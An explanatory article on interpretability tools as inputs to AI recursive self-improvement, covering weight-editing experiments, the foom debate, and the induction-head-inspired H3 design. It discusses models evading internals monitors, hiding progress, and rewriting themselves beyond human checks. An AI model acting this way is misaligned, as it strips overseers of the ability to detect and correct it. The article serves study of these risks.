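# Interpretability Tools as Inputs to AI Systems Improving Their Own Designs

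## What interpretability tools measure, and what it means for AI to improve its own design

Interpretability tools are methods for working out what a neural network represents or computes from its internal numbers. Much of the work on them aims to make AI systems safer. The same tools can also show where a model wastes computation, which part of it produces a mistake, or what its successor should do differently. AI systems now do some of this analysis themselves, occasionally on their own weights.

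Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI so that each generation is better at making the next. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Interpretability tools could speed up RSI. They could also help with oversight, which is people's ability to detect, understand and correct what an AI system does.

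### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations. A very small one might score film reviews, with +1 for praise and −1 for complaint. Its two inputs are the number of times "good" appears and the number of times "not" appears. A unit in the middle computes 2 × good − 3 × not, and the output is 0.5 times the result. The numbers 2, −3 and 0.5 are weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every review. For the review "not good", the middle unit computes 2 − 3 = −1. That value is an activation. It exists only while the network processes this review, and a different review can produce a different value.

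The output is then −0.5, while the right answer is −1. The error is measured by a loss, here the squared difference, 0.25. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one weight changes slightly. For the last weight it is −1, so a small increase in that weight lowers the loss by about the same amount. Training moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, and a setting called the learning rate helps determine how far. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the output becomes −0.6 and the loss falls to 0.16.

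A language model does the same with billions of weights. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a vector, a list of activations that is often thousands of numbers long. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared memory to which each layer adds:

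next x = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks transform each token separately. Because the blocks add their outputs together, an analyst who sets aside some rescaling between steps can split the model's final prediction into contributions from individual components.

The activation of a single neuron is hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that correspond to a recognisable concept.

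### What the tools take in and give out

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. It is trained on labeled activations, for instance those from a thousand true and a thousand false statements, and then classifies new ones. High accuracy shows that the probed layer holds the information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts probing as correlational evidence unless someone also intervenes on what the probe found.

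A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here the f's are the dictionary's directions, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. The analyst gets the dictionary and, for any text, a short list of active features. The features are unlabeled, so a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label. Using a language model for this is one form of automated interpretability, which is interpretability work done by AI systems. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's computation.

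Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers replace an activation x with x + αu while the model runs, where u is the direction and α is the strength, and observe how the behaviour changes. They often find the direction by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction doesn't change how often the model refuses, the label is probably wrong. Editing the weights can make a related change permanent. If u has length 1, replacing a weight matrix W with W − αuuᵀW reduces the matrix's output along u by the fraction α and leaves the rest of its output unchanged.

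Circuit tracing takes one prompt and one output token and produces a graph of the components or features that contributed to that token, with an estimate of how strongly each influenced the next. The analyst then disables some of these components or features and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain a single token, and that the graph may capture only some of the computation behind it. The focus on single tokens is a problem for anyone trying to improve a model's research ability, which involves thousands of tokens.

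These are all white-box methods, because they use a model's internals. Black-box methods, such as benchmarks and adversarial questioning, use only inputs and outputs. Most development relies on black-box methods, which take less time and fewer resources. However, a finite set of tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

### What a finding has to contain to change a design

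Some findings concern waste or faults in training. A useful one identifies the location and cause of the problem, and correcting the cause recovers what the model had lost. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested this with Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, and they told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and no higher than about 162 in the others it checked. It capped the extreme weights in that matrix and also in 19 others, because it wrongly inferred that the damage was more widespread. The copy's accuracy on new mathematics problems rose from 0% to 33%. Capping only the damaged matrix, which the model had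 correctly identified, would have raised accuracy to 55%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%. However, the researchers had planted this fault, and waste in ordinary training may not have a single cause that stands out so clearly.

Other findings are used to edit a capability in an existing model. This requires a direction or component that can be changed to alter the target ability without affecting the rest. Barez and colleagues point out that locating the computation is often not enough, partly because other components can compensate for an altered one. The same 27B model ran into a version of this problem when working on its undamaged weights. Many of its answers never ended, so it compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. The two kinds differed most in the late layers, but its edits there mostly made it worse. A much smaller edit at layer 8, which removed 5% of the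 direction between the two kinds, raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Designing a new architecture or training recipe is the most demanding use of a finding, because the finding has to hold beyond one set of weights. Suppose circuit tracing showed that models of a certain type lose early instructions because one kind of layer overwrites them. A designer could change that kind of layer, but would have to train a new model and compare it with an unchanged one trained with the same amount of compute. The finding is useful if the new model performs better, and more useful if trial and error would have taken longer to reach the same change.

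Zhang and colleagues collected more than 200 papers on putting interpretability to practical use and sorted them by goal: alignment, capability and efficiency. The papers in all three groups use the same methods for locating and steering, so the purpose depends on who uses them.

### Who does the reading

For most of the field's history, a human researcher chose a hypothesis, ran the tool and judged the result. An AI agent can now carry out those steps on another model. Fan and colleagues cite a case from November 2026 in which Takehi and colleagues had a frontier model examine a small reasoning model that kept repeating itself. The frontier model traced the repetition to one direction and removed it from two layers.

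A model can also study itself, though Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In the Fan experiments, the model that did the reasoning ran on fixed weights throughout a session and edited a second copy of them. It read activations through a Python session and had no private view of the network. Whether models can report on their internal states without such tools is a separate question. Results differed greatly by model size. With the same tools, the 2B model made no edits, while the 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights, which broke them. Only the 27B model took measurements before editing and acted on the results. The comparison covers one model family and very few sessions at each size.

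### Research automation, RSI and narrow RSI

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research by the methods human researchers use, with or without insight into model internals. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 calls this AI R&D automation and notes that people often use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for its complete form, with no human intervention. That usage depends on how much of the work AI does, whereas *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises whether the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory could hand all its coding to AI without meeting that condition. *ReSI* (2026) summarises a similar distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who separated self-modification and improvement within a fixed algorithm from RSI, which requires each new version to be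 better at optimising the versions after it.

None of this requires one program to rewrite its own code. In the taxonomy of *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), improvement through automated research compounds "across systems, not within one". Lermen objects in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that this use of the term has drifted from its older meaning. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about recursive self-improvement (RSI) in 2008, he was describing narrow RSI, in which an AI understands and rewrites the cognitive algorithm it runs on. He expected this to lead to very fast progress, and much of the worry that interpretability could accelerate AI development starts with that idea.

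Two example agents illustrate the difference. The first has to speed up a training run. It tries learning rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and keeps 0.03 because it gives the lowest loss. This procedure works without an explanation of why 0.03 did best. Fortune (2026) reported a larger version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a coding agent ran 700 experiments over two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they sped up training by 11%. Such work is research automation, and it becomes part of RSI if the better-trained models go on to run better experiments.

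The other agent keeps losing instructions that it read 50,000 tokens earlier. It traces the circuit that carries old instructions forward, finds the step where the signal fades, and rewrites the weights there. It then returns to work with a longer memory, which helps it with the next rewrite. Lermen gives a similar example of narrow RSI, in which a model realises that its working memory is too small for research and edits it directly. Lermen doubts that present systems could do this, since an agent may notice the limit without knowing how to fix it.

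The largest gain in the Fan experiments came from changing something like memory. Some layers of Qwen3.5 carry a running summary of the text, and a parameter controls how fast the summary fades. In one session the model raised that parameter by the same amount in all 48 such layers, reasoning that faster fading would keep long arguments from getting stuck. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. But a uniform shift across every layer is closer to tuning a learning rate than to rewriting a circuit. In two other sessions the model changed a related fading rate, raising it in one and lowering it in the other, and withdrew both edits, which gives little sign of a settled understanding of the mechanism. Every session started from the original weights, so no edited model went on to make the next edit.

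*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) does use each edited model to produce the next. A model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes a program that edits its own weights. The system keeps the best of eight candidates if it beats the current model on 500 hidden problems, and the edited model then carries out the next round. The gains over five rounds were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. Picking the best of eight on a fixed set of problems inflates the measured gains, and on separate problems the total gain was 1.45 points. The loop is recursive in form, but full RSI would also require the edited models to be better editors. The gains show no sign of that, although diminishing returns on a single task could hide a small improvement.

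A writer in the online discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls self-modification "hard" RSI and building a successor "easy" RSI, and suspects that the hard kind may be impossible with neural networks. These two experiments make it difficult to maintain that it is completely impossible, but we don't yet know how much small edits to trained weights can achieve.

### Speed and oversight have different units

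A tool that speeds self-improvement saves time or computing power. For one experiment, the measure might be the number of training runs needed to reach a given score. For a whole company, it can be years of progress per calendar year. Salvaggio reports one such estimate, by the evaluation group METR, that Anthropic's models gained in one year what would earlier have taken two. Measures of oversight include the share of hidden faults or deceptions that people catch with the tool, the rate of false alarms, and how often a correction holds, none of which can be converted into months saved.

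The same finding can be used to improve a model or to monitor it. For example, weakening the direction that separates finished from unfinished answers made a model slightly better. A developer could instead leave the weights unchanged and monitor that direction for signs that a model has got stuck.

The two uses of interpretability also have different baselines. For speeding up design, the alternative is trial and error, and Karpathy's agent shows how far trial and error can get. For oversight, the alternatives are black-box tests and reading what a model writes down as its reasoning. Automated interpretability could be much better than the alternatives for one use and barely better for the other. If it is better for both, the outcome depends on whether people can check new designs as quickly as AI systems produce them.

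## The case that a self-understanding AI would improve faster, and the replies

The argument that an AI would improve faster if it understood itself is older than today's large neural networks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky argued this and the economist Robin Hanson disputed it. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

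### A program that rewrites its own algorithms

Yudkowsky divided the work of a mind into levels. One level is knowledge, such as how gravity works, and another is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method. Both depend on cognitive algorithms, which in humans are the neural circuits for tasks such as storing memories and recognising objects. People can't observe these circuits by introspection, and Yudkowsky thought this led people to underestimate them. The algorithms also need a designer, which was natural selection for humans and is at first the programmers for an AI.

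Suppose an AI has to improve X, an algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses X for its own memory, it can switch to the improved version, X+1. It has then taken over the design of its own cognitive algorithms. Yudkowsky saw no precedent for this in human history, because farming and science left people's neural circuits much as they were.

He compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in proportion to time, y = m·t. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows at a rate proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, which makes the growth exponential. Over ten years, a $100 bond at 10% pays $100 in interest in the first case and about $159 in the second.

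Yudkowsky didn't think that such a simple equation could describe a self-improving AI. He cared more about how many further improvements each improvement makes possible, a number he called k by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. With k = 0.5, ten improvements lead to five more, then to 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. With k = 1.1, the tenth round after the first brings about 26, and later rounds keep growing. He expected a real system either to stall or to explode, since steady progress would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but no further. The early AI program EURISKO modified some of its own rules of thumb, gained a little and then stopped improving. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), some people use the term RSI for any feedback from AI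 capabilities to AI improvement, and others only for strong feedback.

Understanding matters to this argument because it changes how an AI searches for improvements. Natural selection tries small variations on the present design. A designer with what Yudkowsky called insight knows something about the structure of the problem and can skip most of the possibilities. In his chess example, the computer Deep Blue searched through raw sequences of moves, while Garry Kasparov relied on regularities that made most of that search unnecessary. An AI that tries a thousand training settings searches as Deep Blue did. If an interpretability tool showed why one setting fails, the AI could rule out many of the others without trying them.

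Hanson's counterexample was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. That may explain why the team's progress didn't accelerate, but it doesn't answer Hanson's general point. If good cognitive algorithms also depend on thousands of small insights, an AI won't improve itself much by understanding one memory circuit.

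### Why neural networks seemed to close this route

The AI in Yudkowsky's example can read its own source code. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked, describe the background in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They recall that no approach to AI worked well in 2003, so it was reasonable to guess that progress would require understanding intelligence. Researchers with that understanding could build a small, clean "seed AI" and leave it to improve itself. Deep learning then produced capable systems without that understanding.

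In a conventional program the code is fairly short and separate from the data, so an AI could improve the code and leave the data alone. A trained network mixes the two in its weights. No part of the file is labeled as the memory algorithm, and checking that a change has preserved some other property may be about as complicated as the network itself. The LessWrong wiki's *Recursive self improvement* accordingly lists neural networks among the architectures that would have a harder time improving themselves. (LessWrong is an online forum that has hosted much of this debate.)

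Soares and Bensinger think the original argument still holds. They say its main purpose was to show that AI could far surpass people, and they consider it plausible that the first general AI could study its own architecture and get a large boost. A commenter disputes their history, saying that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI. If so, deep learning contradicted a central expectation. But we can't tell from either version of the history whether interpretability could make a network as readable as the code Yudkowsky imagined. Lermen expects narrow RSI to become possible eventually, perhaps because automated researchers will discover more interpretable architectures.

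### The 2023 argument for skipping training

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), a LessWrong post by a physicist new to AI alignment, describes how an existing network might become readable. The author had withdrawn an earlier version after a reader worried that it could spread a dangerous idea, and published this one after OpenAI began using GPT-4 to interpret the older model GPT-2. The argument has roughly these premises:

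1. An AI becomes good enough at interpretability to work out the algorithms that its own network implements.
2. It can write at least some of those algorithms as ordinary code and replace the corresponding parts of the network.
3. The code runs efficiently on available hardware.
4. Code is easier to reason about than weights, so the AI can find improvements that it would have missed in the network.
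5. Each improvement makes enough others possible (k > 1), and intelligence can go far beyond what deep learning alone can reach.
6. The AI's abilities outgrow the training that kept its behaviour acceptable, and nobody has a general solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

The claim about alignment is needed only for the conclusion that rapid improvement would be fatal. The author calls the efficiency of the extracted code "maybe my shakiest hypothesis", because graphics processors already multiply matrices very well. The conversion could leave some parts as a network, and the research might take an AI a couple of years.

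A better AI design normally needs months of training before it can contribute to the next one. An AI that edits its own code could skip the training run, testing a change and using it at once without the supercomputer on which it was trained. The length of each design cycle matters a great deal in theory because, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can't head towards infinity in a finite time unless that length rapidly approaches zero.

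Soares (2023) argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that people who understood how models work could use that understanding to build better ones. This argument assumes much less than one in which an AI rewrites itself. Soares supports interpretability research and guessed at the time that it was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. However, he expected that if the research succeeded enough to matter for safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements before they had made AI safe.

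In 2025 David Manheim described a danger between these two, which he called "hyper-introspection". A model with this ability would have tools to inspect its own weights, activations and gradients. It could trace a mistake to part of the network or to training data, then propose or make a correction. Developers might want this for error correction and safety. Manheim worries that people have only rough heuristics for judging such changes, while the system would understand itself better than they do. One objection is that diagnosing a fault and editing oneself to pursue a goal are separate abilities. Manheim agrees, but points out that the same companies are developing both.

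In the discussion below Lermen's article, a commenter argued that AI is good at simple, repetitive tasks but has great difficulty making even one conceptual breakthrough. Interpretability would suit it, since a model could examine millions of tiny circuits in its own network and adjust each of them. This would also answer Hanson, because a system that can make millions of small changes doesn't depend on a few key insights. The argument would still hold if AI were good at breakthroughs, since they would only speed up improvement further. Another commenter regarded a good interpretability pipeline that AI systems can use on themselves as one of the most likely immediate causes of catastrophe.

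The LessWrong user strawberry-calm replied to Lermen by distinguishing two kinds of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a reply also published as *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*. In introspective RSI, an AI observes and modifies its own thinking, with access that no outsider has. For example, it might notice which of its habits won a game and decide to use them more. Extrospective RSI relies on research automation, and the system that does the research is separate from the one it improves. For example, an AI might build different software around itself and compare the versions on a mathematics benchmark.

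The distinction matters for oversight because extrospective research leaves code and experimental results that people can inspect, while introspective changes might happen entirely within a model's activations. strawberry-calm expects the distinction to become less clear. The experiments with Qwen3.5 already fit both categories, because the model edited a copy of its own weights but did so through commands that people could read. Another participant, apparently the Turchin who wrote *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, doubts that RSI would be easy, because an AI trying to hide its progress would have to test each new version in secret.

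### Whether a network can model itself

A commenter on the 2023 post objected that a network already packs more features into its activations than it has neurons, so it would need a larger network to represent them all explicitly. That network would need a still larger one to represent it, and so on. The author replied that networks seem to contain separable circuits, so an AI could interpret them one at a time.

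The objection isn't decisive, because an AI can improve itself without holding a complete model of itself in its activations, just as a programmer can fix a fault in an operating system without memorising it. The AI can study one piece at a time, save its findings to a file and return to them later. But this doesn't help when a behaviour depends on many pieces interacting, and other components often compensate for an edited one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more general concern that faithful explanations become more complex along with the system until people can't use them. An AI might cope with a much longer explanation than a person could, in which case the complexity of large models would hold back human oversight more than self-improvement.

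### Whether the extracted code would be better

The best example for the 2023 argument is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo a prime, which is like adding hours on a clock. The network learned to represent the numbers as angles and combine them with trigonometry. Once someone understands what it computes, a few lines of code can do the same thing faster and more precisely.

A commenter with two decades of experience with neural networks replied that arithmetic is a special case. Planning might use a search procedure that is easy to write as code, but much of its power comes from judging which options are worth exploring. Large networks supply those judgements, and the commenter doubted that code could make them with much less computation. Replacing a network with fixed code would also lose its ability to keep learning. The author answered that training can only find algorithms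 it can reach through a series of small improvements, whereas a designer can go directly to the finished algorithm. Evolution, for example, never produced steel bones, although they would be stronger, because a partly developed recipe for steel is of no use to an animal.

If code made a tenth of a model's computation instantaneous, the model would run at most 1.11 times as fast, because the other nine tenths would take as long as before. A tenfold speedup would require code to replace nine tenths of the computation. The commenter accepts that some functions would benefit and therefore calls the argument "a minor, not a major, concern". For arithmetic, letting the model use a calculator or write a program is an easier way to get much of the benefit, and it requires no knowledge of the model's weights.

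Better algorithms may exist without being hidden in a network. The steel analogy itself suggests that training would not have found them, in which case reading the weights would not reveal them. An AI might still learn from the weights which problem a component solves and then invent a better solution. But inventing that solution is a separate research task that the original argument did not include, and interpretability would help only with identifying the problem.

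### Whether direct editing can compete with scaling

A sceptic in the Lermen discussion pointed out that compute, human research and experiments have driven AI progress, while transparency and direct modification have brought poor returns. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, similarly said in an interview with Wiblin that researchers took a simple, flexible learning algorithm, gave it enormous amounts of data and computing power, and judged it by its outputs, with little reason to ask how it produced them.

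Several people who replied to Soares in 2023 could think of few or no capability gains from interpretability. One had seen only two relevant papers on language models, both from the same laboratory. But this commenter also relayed an argument, from a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, that this could change as models become more expensive, because testing modifications will cost more and a diagnosis that avoids a failed training run will be more valuable. The cost of experiments therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the interpretability tools.

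Trial and error can also miss faults, because a model can still learn despite them. In the discussion of *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021), one participant described spending days on a model with disappointing accuracy. The cause was a bug in the matrix multiplication routine, and the participant had not imagined that training could partly compensate for it. Another had improved three peer-reviewed methods whose inventors did not fully understand why they worked. One of the methods calculated two gradients at each step but ignored the first when updating the weights, and using both gave better results. These anecdotes show that understanding a system can lead to gains that scores alone had not revealed. But both people found them by studying code and training methods, without needing to read a network's activations.

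An AI making millions of tiny edits would also have trouble measuring whether each one helped. If a model solves 60% of the problems on a benchmark of 500, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so the score can't show whether an edit adds a hundredth of a point. Testing both versions on the same problems reduces the noise, as does measuring the loss over millions of tokens. But accepting small changes because they lower the loss is close to what ordinary training does, and training adjusts all the weights at once. Circuit-by-circuit editing is therefore worthwhile only if it finds improvements that gradients miss. The steel-bones argument gives a reason to think some exist, but no estimate of how many.

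The 2021 post itself predicts that self-improvement will bypass interpretability. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. The author expected the same to happen to architectures and learning algorithms, so that networks would reorganise themselves as they learned, without needing to read research papers or analyse their own weights. People would find these networks harder to interpret. A commenter objected that the parts of such a network would still have to exchange information in a form the others could use. That might make the network more interpretable, because researchers can already apply a language model's final output step to its middle layers and often get readable words. The author replied that interpretability was not necessarily doomed, but that the resources it requires could grow faster than people's willingness to provide them.

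### Whether understanding would preserve goals

Self-understanding might also make improvement safer. Lermen argues that an AI capable of narrow RSI would probably know how its weights encode its preferences, and could keep those preferences while changing other things. An AI that trains a successor from scratch would face the same alignment problem as human developers do, and each generation could drift further from the original goals.

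Self-understanding could remove a source of delay. The 2023 post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* argues that a less capable AI that can't be sure of a successor's goals has a reason to work with people on alignment and to slow the race to build more powerful systems. An AI that could rewrite itself and keep its memories and goals would lose that reason. The post treats avoiding the uncertainty about a successor's goals as one of the dangers of self-rewriting.

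Whether stable goals are desirable depends on the goals. A commenter on the 2023 post expects an aligned AI to remain aligned as it refines its algorithms, but the same stability would also preserve a misaligned AI's goals. Developers could benefit from comparing a goal's representation before and after an edit. The post's author doubts that they will find such a representation, since a goal may only be a description of a network's overall behaviour rather than a separate component. In that case the AI would also have difficulty finding one, and could not simply copy its preferences into the new version. Soares and Bensinger expect self-improvement to make a system harder to understand and align.

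### Who gains more from the same tool

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) observes that models nobody understands are harder to improve and riskier to rely on. A better interpretability tool would therefore probably help with both problems, though perhaps not equally.

Developers can often check a tool's results more easily than overseers can. If a tool produces 100 diagnoses of why a model performs badly and only 30 are right, developers can try all the suggested changes, keep the ones that lower the loss or raise a benchmark score, and lose only some computing time on the rest. Overseers who use the tool to look for hidden deception can't sort right answers from wrong ones this way, because a model that deceives successfully also behaves well in tests. A partly correct explanation may be enough to improve a model, but a safety guarantee has to hold even for the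 case that the explanation left out. This would also explain why Soares expects capability gains to come first.

Even supporters of interpretability accept a version of this limit. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah values the tools most for auditing a model before release. If the model has learned something dangerous, developers can discard it and try again. Olah adds that this requires an AI that is not actively trying to deceive the tools. According to Manheim, developers could break that condition by accident if they train a model to satisfy a monitor of its internals, because they may select for models that hide their goals from the monitor. Capability work has a similar problem when a model learns to exploit a benchmark, but developers have a better chance of noticing it once they use the model for real work.

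Oversight also has to cover situations that nobody has tested. *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, which summarises a talk at MIT, argues that most research of this kind will advance capabilities rather than oversight. An advanced AI would keep learning as it worked and do much of its thinking through its surroundings, such as notes and other programs, so its weights would only partly explain its behaviour. *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that the most efficient way to predict such a system may be to run it in the relevant environment. That is acceptable to a developer who wants a higher score, but much less so to an overseer who has to know beforehand whether the system would do something irreversible.

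Checks that take little compute help less with new architectures, because developers have to train a new model to test each one, and a good result in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

The argument that interpretability helps oversight more than capability research depends on what other methods each can use. Nanda's account suggests that trial and error is a strong alternative to interpretability in capability research. Black-box methods are weaker for detecting whether a model is concealing something, because reasoning that it neither writes down nor reveals in its behaviour is visible only in its internals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, so a good output is not always enough. A modest interpretability tool could therefore improve oversight a lot without speeding up research much.

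These arguments reach different conclusions partly because they concern tools of different quality. A tool that is often wrong can already suggest changes worth testing, although trial and error may find the same changes nearly as fast. Much of a tool's value for oversight comes only when it works on a model that is trying to evade it. The 2023 post describes a hoped-for "sweet spot" in which people can detect deceit but an AI can't yet convert itself into code. This is hard to rely on because capability work tolerates more error, though converting a large network into efficient code would require far more than spotting a fault.

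### Proposed restraints

The simplest proposal in the 2023 post is to forbid an AI to examine its own weights. A commenter pointed out that the AI might train a "twin" on other hardware and study that instead. Another replied that a separately trained twin would have different weights and probably different goals, so it would be a poor guide to the original. The author extended the ban to every copy of the AI. This would cover the experiments in which a model edited a second copy of its own weights, but a closely related model could still do the same work. Another commenter noted that banning AI systems from examining any model's weights would also prevent them from helping to audit each other, which is what most alignment researchers mean by automated interpretability.

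Another suggestion is to teach the AI that reflecting on itself is dangerous, since a well-intentioned system might otherwise do it. This requires describing the danger, which is why the author once withdrew the post. It also works only if the AI's training stays effective as its abilities grow, and the argument for the danger assumes that it won't.

Soares proposes that interpretability researchers stop publishing insights that could significantly advance capabilities, and instead share them within a network of people across organisations who have promised not to use them for that purpose. Soares admits that secrecy slows research, and considers it more urgent to keep direct capability research private. One supporter suggested confidentiality agreements, lists of trusted organisations and secure communication channels, and accepted that this would reduce efficiency.

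The strongest objection to secrecy is that interpretability includes tools as well as insights, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. One commenter who made this point would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could easily look inside their models by then. This is a rare attempt to quantify the trade-off between speed and oversight, though it is a judgement without supporting data. Another commenter worried that only cautious researchers would keep their work secret, leaving the fastest progress to people who assume that capable systems will be aligned automatically. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from using its own findings to build a better model.

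The 2023 post also proposes keeping intelligent machines out of interpretability research, while allowing narrow tools that help people do it. It adds, more as a wish, that nobody should use interpretability to improve capabilities until people understand what they are doing. One reader thought OpenAI's automated work slightly reduced the risk of catastrophe because it helped people check a system, and that the danger was in removing people from the process. The author replied that self-improvement could be too fast for human checks to matter. But if AI systems keep changing while only people are allowed to interpret them, the checks will fall behind for the same reason. The 2021 post predicted this problem and concluded that people would have to hand interpretability over to AI systems they already trust.

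## Architectures designed from findings about model internals

When Soares warned in 2023 that interpretability could help people build better models, one group had already used it that way. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, a mechanism in language models, and gave AI safety as their motive. That December, researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo used tasks from the study to design a new kind of layer.

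### Induction heads

An attention block contains many attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of those tokens' values. If one earlier token matches well, the head mostly copies information from that token.

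Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how models continue a sequence that they have already seen once. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers produce the next word:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
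2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer looks for a token that came just after "cat". It finds "sat" and makes "sat" a more likely continuation.

The second head, the induction head, works even on random tokens, so it doesn't rely on a memorised table of common phrases. A one-layer model can't do this because its heads run in parallel and can't use each other's output.

In the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same point, the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. The change also caused new mistakes. For example, the models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

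To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key was a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a learned number between 0 and 1. The key at "sat" can now contain information about "cat" without relying on an earlier layer. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the removal test to larger models. On artificial sequences, the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion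 did much worse.

Smeared keys were meant as an experiment, but they were already a design change whose effect a claim about internals had correctly predicted.

### H3 and Hyena

The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. State-space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size, the state, which they update at each token. In 2022 they were worse at predicting text than transformers, the standard attention-based models. Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

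They trained small models on two tasks that they took from the work on induction heads. One was to repeat the token that had followed a special marker. The other was associative recall, where the correct continuation of "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2. Attention scored 100% on both. An existing state-space model, S4D, scored 36% and 86%, and another, Gated State Spaces, scored 7% and 78%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens at different positions. Their new layer, H3, was designed to do both:

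output = Q × long(short(K) × V)

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. "Short" is a memory of the last few tokens, "long" is a memory of the whole sequence, and × multiplies matching entries. When the model reads the 2 in "a 2", the short memory still holds the key for "a", so the first multiplication stores the 2 in the long memory. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication uses its query to retrieve the 2.

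Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With about 125 million parameters, H3 reached 21.0 on a standard collection of web text, compared with 20.6 for a transformer, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D. A hybrid model that combined H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

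These results are weaker evidence for the value of interpretability than they might seem. The faster generation came from the fixed-size state, which earlier state-space models also had. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, its perplexity fell to 19.8. So once a model had some attention layers to handle recall, the layer designed for recall lowered perplexity by only 0.2 points compared with its predecessor.

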